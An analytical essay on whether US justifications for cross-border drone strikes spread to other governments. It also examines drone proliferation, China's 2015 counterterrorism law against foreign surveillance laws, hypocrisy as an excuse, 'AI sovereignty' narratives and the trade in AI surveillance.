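The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The United States relied partly on that right when it killed suspected members of al-Qaeda in countries such as Yemen and Pakistan. Applying Article 51 to these killings took some interpretation, because al-Qaeda was a private group, any attack the suspects were planning had not yet happened, and the country they were living in had usually not attacked anyone.

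### What the United States argued

The International Court of Justice has held in at least three cases that a state may use force in self-defence on another's territory only if that other state is responsible for the attack. Uganda lost on this point after it sent troops into Congo, because the court found too little evidence that Congo was behind the armed groups attacking Uganda from its territory. Opinion has shifted since September 11, 2001, when Security Council resolutions lent legitimacy to the American intervention in Afghanistan. A broader reading has gained ground, according to Schmidt and Trenta (2018), in *Changes in the Law of Self-Defence*, and it allows that a group such as al-Qaeda can itself commit an armed attack. (This Schmidt is not the co-author of the torture studies.)

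The country where the group operates may have done nothing wrong. The United States argued that a state may still strike there without permission if the local government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Russia used the same argument between July and September 2002, when it threatened to attack Chechen fighters in Georgia. The United States carried out its first targeted killing by drone outside Afghanistan that November, in Yemen.

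Timing was the hardest part of the American legal argument. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a threat that is "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". President Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 went well beyond this by claiming a right to act against threats "before they are fully formed". Several international organisations rejected that claim. The Obama administration kept the word "imminent" but widened its meaning.

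In a November 2011 paper that leaked in January 2013, the Justice Department set out tests for striking American citizens who were senior leaders of al-Qaeda: whether there was a window of opportunity, whether striking then would reduce harm to bystanders, and whether it might prevent a future disaster. Attorney General Eric Holder gave similar tests in a speech in March 2012.

Suppose intelligence officers find a man who has planned several bombings. He is in a remote house and will leave tomorrow. Under the *Caroline* test, they would have to show that another attack was about to happen. Under the 2011 paper, the risk of never finding him again counts towards calling the threat imminent, even if they know of no particular plot. The tests became somewhat stricter in 2016, when the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, put the immediacy of the threat back among the factors to consider,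 along with the probability and likely scale of an attack.

The United States also made a broader argument that did not depend on imminence. In 2003 the Bush administration told the UN that it was at war with al-Qaeda, which it said was present in more than 60 countries, and that it could target the group's members unless they had surrendered or were otherwise out of the fight. Egan later said that imminence played an important role "as a matter of policy" even where the law did not require it. For some strikes, then, the imminence test was a limit the government had set for itself and could drop.

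Under all of these tests, officials rather than software weighed the intelligence and approved the killing. The CIA sometimes struck people without knowing who they were, because they looked or behaved like militants. In February 2002 it attacked three men, one of whom it suspected was Osama bin Laden, and later made clear that it had no specific evidence about him. People did the matching in that case, and AI-generated target lists came later.

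### How practice becomes law

International law can change without a new treaty. A rule of customary law needs both state practice, meaning what governments do and say, and *opinio juris*, their belief that the law requires or permits it. Practice can also change how lawyers read an existing treaty, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires them to take account of how the parties have applied it. Schmidt and Trenta think the law of self-defence has changed in this second, more modest way. The text of Article 51 is the same, but some governments now read it more loosely.

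A powerful state that defends its strikes in public gains some influence over the rules for everyone else, and American officials knew it. "We are establishing precedents that other nations may follow," Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said in April 2012. Asma Jahangir, a UN investigator, had warned of an "alarming precedent" after an American drone strike in Yemen ten years earlier.

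However, a strike can help change customary law only if the state acknowledges it and justifies it in legal terms, and other states share the justification. For years the United States would not officially confirm that its programme existed. Banka and Quinn (2018), in *Killing Norms Softly*, call this "quasi-secrecy", in which a practice stays officially secret while almost everyone knows about it.

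Banka and Quinn start with a 1976 executive order that banned assassination without defining it. Until 2001, American governments treated the order as a tight constraint on killing chosen individuals. In Banka and Quinn's model, a government that wants to escape such a constraint first changes its policy in secret. When journalists find out, officials refuse to confirm or deny the reports, then leak flattering details without acknowledging anything on the record. If there is no great outcry, they admit to the practice and defend it, but keep much of the detail secret. By then the public has had years to get used to it. When the Obama administration published its figures for strikes and civilian deaths in 2016, the reaction was muted.

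Banka and Quinn explain how the practice became acceptable to the American public, Congress and courts, not to foreign governments. They don't claim that anyone planned the whole sequence. The timing still matters abroad, because from 2002 any government could see that the United States was killing people in other countries and facing few consequences, and could learn from the practice or take it as permission. Governments could not quote the widened definition of "imminent" until 2011 or 2012, so any that struck across a border before then must have had some other justification.

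### Governments that adopted the argument

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Fisk and Ramos 2014) describes preventive self-defence as a "cascading norm", a term that recalls the middle stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle. This claim is broader than the argument about imminence, because preventive self-defence includes using force against threats that have not yet taken shape.

Schmidt and Trenta looked for the Obama administration's version of the legal argument in the statements and conduct of American allies and other military powers. They concluded that Britain, Australia and Israel had accepted it in practice and as law. France and India had moved towards it in practice and rhetoric without giving a clear legal opinion. Pakistan had carried out its own strike without fully justifying it. Brazil had not followed at all, and at the UN in 2013 it criticised American targeting.

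Schmidt and Trenta's rule of thumb is that at least a third of states, about 64 of the UN's 193 members, must accept a new meaning before a cascade begins. They found clear legal acceptance in four, including the United States. They also give extra weight to powerful states, but this makes the conclusion depend heavily on an assumption about whose opinion counts. Four close partners agree on a reading of Article 51, which is good evidence that the reading spread among them but little evidence about the other 189 states.

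Even among the four, some of the influence ran from Israel to the United States. Israel was killing suspected militants before the United States did, and American officials used to criticise it for "extrajudicial killings". In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court declined to ban the policy and called for each case to be judged separately. It treated a militant's rest between attacks as preparation for the next attack, which largely removed the need to show an immediate threat. The Obama administration cited that ruling in its memo justifying the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric who died in a 2011 drone strike in Yemen.

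Britain provides the best evidence of American influence. In the early 2000s its government took a narrower view of self-defence than Bush's. The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised before the Iraq war that "some degree of imminence" was necessary and rejected the Bush doctrine as outside international law. As late as January 2014, the barrister Jemima Stratford advised parliamentarians that Britain had not adopted the wider American view, which she considered unlawful.

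In August 2015 a British drone killed a British member of Islamic State in Syria, where Britain was not yet taking part in the air war. Prime Minister David Cameron justified the strike as self-defence. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights investigated and found that ministers and officials were arguing for a more "flexible" understanding of imminence, and that the attorney general had called the *Caroline* threshold too narrow for current threats. The committee warned against too much flexibility and asked for criteria.

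Attorney General Jeremy Wright supplied them in January 2017. He said a government could conclude that an attack was imminent without knowing where it would happen or what form it would take. The wording came from principles that Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, had published in an American law journal in 2012. Egan had drawn on the same principles in 2016. Three months after Wright spoke, Australia's attorney general, George Brandis, also accepted the principles, agreeing with Wright and citing Egan.

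The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. It shows that government lawyers in three countries learned from one another, and from a British author as much as from an American one. It is weaker evidence that the American example made Britain feel free to carry out its own strike. A House of Commons committee had asked for a new definition of "imminence" in its 2003–04 session, well before Obama took office, and Britain had its own reason to act against Islamic State. Stratford's advice was also not the government's position, so the change between 2014 and 2015 may have been smaller than it looks. The American example probably made the strike easier to defend, but it is much less clear whether Britain would have held back from the strike without it.

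India's example suggests that citing a precedent is weak evidence of being influenced by it. After the United States announced its doctrine of pre-emption, Indian ministers said that pre-emption was every nation's right, and that India had a better case against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq. But India's raids on militant camps across the Line of Control in Kashmir came in 2016, shortly after a deadly attack on an Indian army base. If India took the American doctrine as permission, the doctrine had no visible effect for more than a decade. Vladimir Putin similarly said that if preventive force became accepted practice, Russia reserved the right to use it too. But in 2013 he criticised how other countries used drones and said that Russia would not copy them.

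France did not need the United States to introduce it to targeted killing. Its secret services have killed chosen enemies abroad since the Algerian War, in operations known as "homo", short for homicide. The investigative writer Vincent Nouzille has described French policy after 2012 as developing together with American policy, which would be evidence of cooperation.

### Who supplied the drones

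Armed drones have spread much further than the American legal argument. The campaign group Drone Wars UK tracks medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. It does not count the small one-way attack drones common in Ukraine. Its *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, lists 54 countries, compared with 48 in its *Armed Drone Proliferation* in March 2025. A few of the 54 entries are doubtful. For example, Jordan has reportedly retired its drones, and Turkish forces may be flying the ones in Somalia.

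Turkey has been the main supplier of armed drones. Since the beginning of 2021, 24 countries have obtained their first armed drones from it, and eight that already had some have also bought Turkish models. China was an important seller earlier, to countries including Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt and Nigeria, but its exports have declined since Turkey took over the market. The United States, which made drone strikes famous, has supplied mostly European allies, so most new owners got their armed drones from another country.

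Supply also explains the timing better than American precedent does. The United States had been killing people with drones for almost two decades before Turkish drone sales grew rapidly. That growth came just after Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in autumn 2020, in which Turkish drones had a significant impact, according to numerous reports. Buyers may well have learned from that war. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* attributes rising production and exports to current conflicts and to states restocking or expanding their arsenals.

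The American example could still have mattered earlier, by showing other manufacturers what to build. Many analysts thought the Mohajer-10, which Iran displayed in 2023, looked like a clone of the Reaper. But a government can copy an aircraft without adopting the legal case for using it abroad.

In Africa, the consequences for civilians have been severe. The table lists some of the incidents that Drone Wars UK records.

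| Date | Country | Civilians reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 (date of army's admission) | Burkina Faso | Up to 37, in air strikes that survivors attributed to drones |
| January 2023 | Nigeria | 39, according to Human Rights Watch |
| November 2023 | Mali | At least 12, in a series of strikes around Kidal |
| December 2023 | Nigeria | At least 85, at a religious festival |
| January 2026 | Niger | 17, in a crowded market |
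| April 2026 | Nigeria | At least 100, according to local and human rights organisations |

These incidents account for about 290 reported deaths. The true toll of drone strikes in Africa must be much higher, because the table leaves out the wars in Sudan and Ethiopia.

Drone Wars UK describes several African governments as "aping" the counterterrorism strategy of Western states, and they do use similar weapons against armed groups. But in all six of these incidents a government was bombing its own territory, which does not require the American argument. The UN Charter bans force between states, so a government fighting insurgents at home has no need to claim self-defence, call a threat imminent or show that a neighbour is unwilling or unable to act. The strikes therefore can't count as practice supporting the American reading of Article 51, however many there are. Human rights law and the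 law of armed conflict still limit what a government may do at home.

Cross-border strikes are a better test of whether the American precedent made other governments feel free to act, and governments that recently acquired drones have tended to say little about such strikes. In October 2026 Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on its territory, and Chad denied it. If Chad did carry out the attack, the denial would suggest that it still expected to face consequences for admitting it, and so did not feel free to act openly. A denied strike also adds nothing to customary law.

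### Turkey, Pakistan, Ethiopia and China

Turkey is the obvious candidate for a government that borrowed the American argument. It began using armed drones against Kurdish militants in Iraq and Syria soon after its first ones entered service in 2016, and has continued since. Schmidt and Trenta cite the legal scholar Michael Scharf, who lists three operations that governments justified by pointing to American practice: Turkey's offensive in northern Iraq in February 2008, Colombia's air strike on a guerrilla camp in Ecuador a month later, and Kenya's move into Somalia in 2011.

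But in 2008 the Obama administration had not yet taken office or defined imminence, and Turkey had no armed drones. Turkey had also sent tens of thousands of troops into northern Iraq in the 1990s to fight the same enemy, so it was citing the United States as an excuse for something it had long been doing. Turkey's own drones later made such attacks cheaper and less risky for its forces, which probably did more than any legal argument to keep the attacks going.

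Pakistan carried out its first drone strike in September 2015, on its own soil, following a massacre at an army-run school that had killed about 150 people. Schmidt and Trenta say that the strike largely followed the American example. It is plausible that Pakistan copied the technique, since American drones had been hitting its border regions for a decade and its officers could study the results. However, Pakistan's air force was already bombing militants there from crewed aircraft. The drone, called the Burraq, was reportedly based on a Chinese model, and analysts suspect that Pakistan built it under licence. Chinese supply and lessons from American strikes explain the case well enough without assuming that the American example also made Pakistan feel permitted to strike.

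The availability of foreign drones seems to explain Ethiopia's use of them almost entirely. Its government was fighting Tigrayan forces in a civil war when evidence of armed drones emerged in 2021. They reportedly included Chinese Wing Loongs, Turkish TB2s and Iranian Mohajer-6s, and smaller models that allegedly came from the United Arab Emirates. Ethiopia had several foreign suppliers and did not depend on any one of them, and none of those named was the United States. UN condemnation over civilian deaths did not stop the purchases, and larger Turkish drones had arrived by early 2024, according to local media. American restraint after 2001 would probably have made little difference unless it had somehow kept Turkey, China and Iran from developing armed drones.

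In 2013 Liu Yuejin, a senior Chinese police official, disclosed that China had considered using a drone carrying 20 kilograms of TNT to kill Naw Kham, a drug trafficker based in Myanmar. Naw Kham was wanted for the murder of 13 Chinese sailors in 2011. China captured him instead, then tried and executed him. It seems to have chosen capture because a public trial would show off its police and courts, not because officials doubted that a strike would be legal.

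This is only one case, and the motive is an outside interpretation, but it is some evidence against the view that an American precedent is enough to make other states follow. China had seen years of American strikes, had a serious grievance and apparently had the means, but it preferred an arrest for reasons of its own. Schmidt and Trenta count China among the powers that have largely followed the American model in their abstract, but say in their conclusion that it has not. They expected that China might well use drones for targeted killing in future. In November 2026 Drone Wars UK still found no indication that China had carried out a drone strike in any conflict.

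### The strikes on alleged drug boats

The United States has since begun killing suspected traffickers itself. In September 2025 it started attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. On November 30, 2026, it killed six people in the 73rd strike it has disclosed. The Associated Press counted at least 246 dead and UPI at least 249, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The Intercept also counted at least 249, according to DeCamp's *US Executes Six People in Latest Caribbean Boat Strike* (2026).

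The military said "confirmed intelligence" showed the boat was trafficking drugs. It did not name the dead, give their nationalities or say exactly where it had attacked them. Unlike in the early drone campaign, the government announces the strikes itself, but it withholds the evidence for them.

In October 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and called the people it had killed unlawful combatants. This argument resembles the Bush administration's claim to be at war with al-Qaeda more than it resembles Obama's tests. If the conflict is real, the military can target members of the enemy group without showing that any of them poses an imminent threat. But al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people in a single morning. Treating drug smuggling as an armed attack stretches the idea much further, and any government with a trafficking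 problem could make the same argument.

The boat strikes could therefore become a more useful precedent for other governments than the drone campaign was. The clearest sign would be a government whose navy or coast guard switches from arresting smugglers to killing them, and which defends the killings by declaring itself at war with traffickers. When the killings began would matter as much as how the government justified them, because a government that was already killing suspects could cite the American strikes without having changed its conduct. Police in the Philippines, for example, killed thousands of drug suspects after 2016 without any such precedent.

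## Citing foreign surveillance laws as an excuse

Governments seldom publish their legal reasoning for cross-border strikes, but surveillance laws are public, so anyone can compare the foreign laws officials cite with the ones they adopt. China's counterterrorism law of December 27, 2015 is a good case because several officials defended it by citing other countries' laws.

Article 18, the most disputed part of China's counterterrorism law, requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the police and state security agencies decrypt messages. Li Shouwei, an official in the legislature's legal affairs commission, said the rule was basically the same as those of other major countries, according to Xinhua's *Provisions of China's counterterrorism bill inspired by foreign laws* (2015). Reuters' *China says tech firms have nothing to fear from anti-terror law* (2015) reported that four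 days earlier the foreign ministry spokesman Hong Lei had named a specific model, the American Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994.

### What China first asked for

The first draft, which China's legislature published in November 2014, went much further than Article 18. It required companies to build "backdoors" for the government into their products, register their encryption keys before using them, and keep Chinese users' data in China, according to the law firm Covington's *China Enacts Broad Counter-Terrorism Law* (2016). Companies that refused could not offer services in the country. Zhou's *China's Draft Counter-Terrorism Law* (2015) notes that the draft also provided for public cameras and for software that compares images to identify people and licence plates. These provisions were an early legal basis for surveillance AI, but most of the debate was about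 backdoors.

In March 2015 President Obama said China would have to change its draft anti-terrorism law if it wanted to do business with the United States. Two days later Fu Ying, the legislature's spokeswoman, answered that "the US and Britain also have similar requirements", according to the South China Morning Post's *China says anti-terrorism law won't affect network operators*.

The final law dropped the requirements to register keys and store data locally. The law firm Mayer Brown's *China Passes Counter-Terrorism Law* (2016) said the backdoors had been dropped too, while Zhou, in The Diplomat's *China's Comprehensive Counter-Terrorism Law*, thought the law had kept them. Both readings have some basis, because companies no longer had to install an interface in advance, but Article 18 still obliged them to provide "technical interfaces" to agencies preventing or investigating terrorism.

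### The American and British texts

The U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) does require built-in access. A telecommunications carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them under a court order or other lawful authorisation. But the government may not dictate how carriers design their equipment, and the duty does not extend to "information services", which include electronic messaging. A carrier also has no duty to decrypt communications unless it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it.

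If the police want to read messages sent through an app with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys, CALEA does not require the app's provider to help, because the app is an information service. Even a telephone carrier without the keys would have to hand over only the encrypted data. The wording of Article 18 has no such exception, and Mayer Brown pointed out that companies without keys might have no way to comply except by surrendering users' passwords.

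The British comparison is closer. Britain's draft Investigatory Powers Bill of November 2015 would have let the government require the removal of "electronic protection applied by a relevant operator", as quoted by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. This includes encryption a company applies itself. The extent of the power was unclear even in Britain, where a House of Commons committee report, *Investigatory Powers Bill*, recorded businesses' uncertainty about it.

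| Demand on companies | China, from first draft to final law | United States, CALEA | Britain, draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in access for the state | No longer required in advance, but companies must provide interfaces to investigators | Yes for carriers, without a mandated design | Government could order operators to maintain a capability |
| Decrypt communications | Kept | Only if the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it | Government could order it for protection the operator applied |
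| Register keys before use | Dropped | No | No |
| Store users' data in the country | Dropped | No | No |

Two of the demands that China dropped therefore had no model in either text. The installed interface, which China also dropped, had a model at least for telephone networks, and American law supports it better than it supports the decryption duty that China kept. So the legislature did not simply keep what it could defend with a Western example and delete the rest.

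Foreign pressure explains the changes equally well, since the deleted demands were among those that foreign companies and governments had objected to most. One of the deleted demands was also already in a draft Cybersecurity Law, published in July 2015, which required operators of critical networks to store Chinese citizens' personal information in China.

### Which text came first

CALEA is two decades older than the Chinese draft, so Chinese officials could have learned from it. According to K&L Gates' *Draft Investigatory Powers Bill 2015*, the home secretary published the British bill on November 4, 2015, a year and a day after the first Chinese draft, so the bill could not have inspired that draft. Fu may have had older British rules in mind. SCL traces the duty to deliver intercepted material in readable form back to a 2002 order.

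Nobody seems to think that Britain copied China, although the dates of the two drafts would allow it. Similarity and timing are not enough to show influence, and the same standard should apply to the claim that China borrowed from the United States.

China had its own reasons for the law. Chinese experts first discussed a terrorism law after September 11, 2001, and the government seriously considered one from 2005 as it prepared for the Beijing Olympics. Zhou attributes the draft to a series of attacks, including a car attack in Beijing in October 2013 and mass stabbings in Kunming in March 2014. Much of the conduct probably also predated the law. Mattis (2016), in *New Law Reshapes Chinese Counterterrorism Policy and Operations*, thought the law gave a legal basis to activities the security services were already carrying out. Covington doubted that Article 18 would greatly widen the services'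 access to data.

There is some evidence that the drafters learned from foreign laws. Li said they had studied American and European Union laws, and a day before Fu spoke, China's Foreign Ministry said the draft drew on other countries' experience (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2015*, 2015). But if the drafters studied CALEA, they took the duty to assist and left out the limits on it. Mattis considered many of the powers similar to those of Western services, the main difference being that Western services answer to courts and often need their approval to act.

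There is less evidence that foreign surveillance laws made China feel free to pass its own. Nothing suggests that China had wanted such a law but held back for fear of American criticism, which came anyway. China seems to have cited foreign laws mostly as an excuse, though it may also have learned from them how to word the duty in its own law.

The comparisons also kept attention on Article 18. Covington thought Article 19 added more, because it specifically required companies, for the first time, to monitor their own networks for terrorist content and report it.

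### Reactions to Snowden and later cases

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about American and British surveillance, which made it easier for Chinese officials to accuse the United States of double standards. The documents confirmed that the United States had hacked Chinese military computers, mobile phone companies and a leading university. A spokesperson for China's defence ministry said the affair revealed the "true face and hypocritical conduct" of the United States on internet security. The leaks gave China a reply to American complaints about Chinese hacking, but they cannot have prompted that hacking, because Washington had been complaining about it well before they appeared.

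Brazil reacted differently. Before the leaks, President Dilma Rousseff was pursuing closer economic ties with the United States and had planned a state visit to Washington. According to Good Authority's *The U.S. is losing its hypocrisy advantage*, her government probably suspected the Americans were spying on it but found it convenient to stay quiet. After the leaks showed the NSA had spied on the government and the state oil company, Rousseff cancelled the visit, denounced the spying at the United Nations and backed legislation to keep Brazilians' personal data in the country. Brazil's Congress removed that requirement before passing the country's internet law in 2014.

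American spying changed Brazil's plans, so it was not an excuse. Brazil wanted to protect its data from the United States, so it was not treating that spying as permission to do the same. A leading state can therefore spread controls over data by making other governments fear it. The same motive may have contributed to China's demand for local storage, which appeared 17 months after the leaks, although Chinese officials defended the draft as a measure against terrorism.

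Snowden came up again in May 2021, when Belarus forced a passenger plane to land in Minsk and arrested the dissident Roman Protasevich, who was on board. Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States and the European Union of double standards. It pointed to 2013, when the plane of Bolivia's president had to land in Vienna because of false reports that Snowden was on it. The comparison was a clear excuse, since Russia made it after the arrest and in defence of another government.

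Hong Kong officials made a similar comparison when they cited foreign camera networks before the city switched on facial recognition in 2026. Such networks are common, but they are milder than software that can pick one person out of a crowd, so they are a weak precedent for it. CALEA's duty to connect a wiretap is also common but milder than a duty to decrypt, and is a weak precedent for the same reason.

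### What an excuse achieves

An excuse may reduce the consequences a government faces even if it doesn't change the government's plans. Researchers tested this in August and September 2021 on 2,452 American adults, who read two invented scenarios set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gave $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it mistreated refugees. In both, the United States criticised the government and threatened to punish it.

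The researchers randomly varied whether the offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and whether it declined to comment, denied wrongdoing, or accused the United States of a misdeed that independent fact-checkers were said to have confirmed. The table shows the change in support compared with no comment, in percentage points.

| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of the US response | Support for sanctions |
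|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No significant change |

It made little difference whether the reply came from an ally or an adversary. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia was accused and by 22 when Germany was, though the drop seemed smaller for Turkey. Nearly a third of the fall came from people doubting that American criticism was sincere. Fewer people seem to have concluded that the two countries were morally equivalent, which accounted for about 5% of the fall.

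A second experiment, conducted in January 2022 with 3,200 adults, tested replies from the American government. In the election scenario, no reply helped, whether the government dismissed the charge, claimed better motives or promised reform. In the refugee scenario, pointing to America's wider record on refugees recovered about eight points of approval, while admitting fault and describing reforms recovered about eleven.

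These are large effects for a single sentence of rebuttal. But the participants were Americans judging their own government, and lower support for sanctions in a survey doesn't mean a government would decide not to impose them. Fact-checkers also rarely endorse real excuses, and anyone who read CALEA would have seen that it was a poor match for Article 18. Still, the results suggest why officials look for a close and recent comparison, and why a leading state's current conduct is more useful to them than its history.

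The wording of an excuse matters too. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) used survey experiments with Americans and with foreign policy professionals from around the world to test three responses to an accusation of breaking international law. Denying the facts and arguing that special circumstances made the law inapplicable each reduced the American public's support for punishment, but attacking the law itself had no significant effect. The professionals responded similarly. A rebuttal from an international organisation cancelled the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of the argument about circumstances.

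Chinese officials used the two kinds of argument that Morse and Pratt found effective. Hong denied that the law provided a backdoor and said China faced a serious terrorist threat. He did not argue that governments should be free to read everyone's messages. Bush administration officials did the same over torture, disputing how a norm applied rather than the norm itself, which is called applicatory contestation. If Morse and Pratt's findings carry over to surveillance, this is also more effective than rejecting the norm.

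### Hypocrisy and the power to criticise

Repeated excuses may also do damage beyond any single dispute. In an essay reproduced in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013), Farrell and Martha Finnemore argued that American power depends partly on other countries seeing it as legitimate, so American officials have to profess liberal principles that the government can't always follow. Allies usually overlook the gap because they benefit from American leadership and fear retaliation. Leaked documents make the gap harder to overlook, because allies' voters can read them, and also make it easier for adversaries to justify themselves.

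Farrell and Finnemore concluded that the United States would have to bring its words and conduct closer together. They also thought, prematurely, that the leaks had forced it to abandon its campaign of publicly shaming China over hacking. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies.

In *Hypocrisy Hype* (2014), Michael Cohen, then at the Century Foundation, an American think tank, rejected the argument. Cohen wrote that other governments work with the United States because they need it, and that even torture and the invasion of Iraq had not broken its alliances. Some of the outrage was also insincere. France protested over the reported collection of 70 million French phone records, and days later the Wall Street Journal revealed that French agencies had collected them and passed them on. Farrell and Finnemore replied that sincerity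 did not matter, since Rousseff had probably wanted to ignore the spying but public anger had prevented her from doing so.

Two and a half years after the leaks, Chinese officials could answer every American complaint about the Chinese law with a charge of double standards, yet the legislature still removed some of what Washington had complained about. The leaks seem to have made American criticism easier to answer without making it useless.

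Such charges can also be seen more hopefully, since accusing someone of a double standard implies that there is a standard both parties should meet. The governments that brought up Guantánamo at the United Nations in 2007 did not defend torture, and Fu called for no double standard in "universal Internet regulation rules", according to China's State Council (2015). The legal scholar Lieblich finds that pointing to a critic's record can sometimes serve a public function in international law. The Munich Security Conference acknowledges many countries' longstanding demands for greater justice, but warns that governments also use the charge to attack the idea of universal rules.

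Two governments can settle a charge of hypocrisy by both behaving better or both behaving worse, so it matters which norm the accuser affirms. Brazil wanted the United States to stop spying, so its complaint supported a rule against spying. Chinese officials endorsed privacy and free speech in general terms, but China's aim was to get the United States to stop objecting, and the comparison its officials pressed supported the expectation that any government may order companies to decrypt data.

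### "AI sovereignty" as a justification

A government that appeals to sovereignty does not need a foreign example, because it is claiming that outsiders have no say. China also used this argument in 2015, when its foreign ministry called the country's counterterrorism law a domestic affair.

Russia is the possible leading state in *The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026), an article in *Big Data & Society*. Its framework borrows from "reflexive control", a Soviet strategic concept in which one side influences another's decisions by shaping how the other side sees the situation. Asmolov identifies three Russian narratives: AI is a tool of global power and domination, Western AI threatens a country's culture, and AI makes the state more efficient. A government that accepted all three would have reasons to build its own systems, keep foreign ones out and use AI widely in administration,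 and it could describe each step as self-defence.

But governments have plenty of other reasons to talk this way. American spying was enough to make Brazil want to keep its citizens' data at home, without any Russian narrative. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) traces the idea of digital sovereignty to the growing power of online platforms, especially after the American election of 2016. Asmolov also wants to separate the legitimate concerns of poorer countries from authoritarian influence.

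Of the three narratives, the claim about culture would be the most useful for tracing Russian influence. Any government might want efficiency or worry about foreign power, but if one began to describe Western AI as a cultural threat, in the terms Russia uses and after contact with Russian officials, coincidence would be a less likely explanation. Even then, the evidence would be weaker if the government had already decided to restrict foreign AI.

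AI Now also describes how states invoke sovereignty against large technology companies, which then adopt the same language to sell to those states. Where that happens, a government's contracts may be better evidence than its speeches of why it chose a particular system.

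## The trade in AI surveillance

Researchers have used contracts, loans and sellers' press releases to work out who sells surveillance AI to whom. Their findings help show whether sellers spread only the tools or also the idea that governments may legitimately use them.

### What the sellers offer

The best-known product is the "safe city" package, also sold as a "smart city". It often includes thousands of street cameras with software that recognises faces and licence plates. Chinese packages often add a control room where the police can follow people through public space in real time, according to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*. Other products work on communications, such as network filtering equipment, which inspects internet traffic and can block particular websites or apps. Security services also plant spyware on people's phones or computers, which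 makes it both surveillance and a cyber attack, as War on the Rocks points out.

Sellers often supply money and staff along with the technology. According to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, can charge up to 30% less than its competitors, partly because of Chinese state subsidies and cheap loans from China's Exim Bank. Huawei also helps customers who struggle to run what they bought. In 2018, after Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of the opposition leader Bobi Wine, Huawei engineers who shared an office with them reportedly helped them read his encrypted messages and track his location. Huawei denied the allegations.

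### Who sells to whom

In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published an index of AI surveillance in 176 countries. At least 75 of them were using it. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Advanced democracies were more likely to use it than closed autocracies (51% against 37%). But the index recorded only whether a country had the technology, not how much it had or what it did with it. One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled the index, which Feldstein described as a snapshot.

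The April 2025 version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. The researchers started from the 1,300 sources behind the Carnegie index and confirmed that 313 of them described actual deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the index, and of 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in a financial database. The study is still a working paper, although the American Economic Review has invited a resubmission, according to Kao's website.

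China made 250 of these deals and the United States 215. China's lead is proportionally larger in the number of countries it sold to, 83 against 57 for the United States. But the two together account for less than 30% of all deals. Germany was the second-largest exporter of smart city systems, with 124 deals to China's 158.

The table shows the average number of deals per importing country, among the 100 largest economies.

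| Supplier | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China accounted for about 26% of the deals made by autocracies and weak democracies and 9% of those made by mature democracies, so even the first group made most of its deals with other suppliers.

These averages could reflect general trade patterns, because mature democracies tend to be richer and some exporters sell more of everything to certain countries. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies, such as robotic and genomic products. For each exporter, they estimated roughly this quantity:

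$$\text{tilt} = (S_A - S_D) - (F_A - F_D)$$

Here $S_A$ is the share of autocracies and weak democracies to which the exporter sold any surveillance AI, and $S_D$ is the same share for mature democracies. $F_A$ and $F_D$ are the corresponding shares for other frontier technologies. The estimates also adjust for the size of the buyer's economy and its distance from the exporter. If an exporter sold more of everything to autocracies, the second bracket would cancel the first, and the tilt would be zero.

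China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, beyond any difference in its sales of other frontier technologies (estimate 0.222, standard error 0.103). No other exporter had as large a gap. The American estimate was −0.015 (standard error 0.077), so there is no sign of a gap in either direction.

China specialises in exporting surveillance AI. It was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to any given country, relative to its exports of other frontier technologies and to what other countries export.

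The Chinese tilt is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since the standard error is consistent with anything from about 2 to 42 percentage points. The comparison with other technologies may also be weaker evidence than it appears. China probably sells something in these broad categories to almost every country, so a tilt would be hard to see in them. However, the main results also hold when Beraja and colleagues count deals rather than just whether two countries traded.

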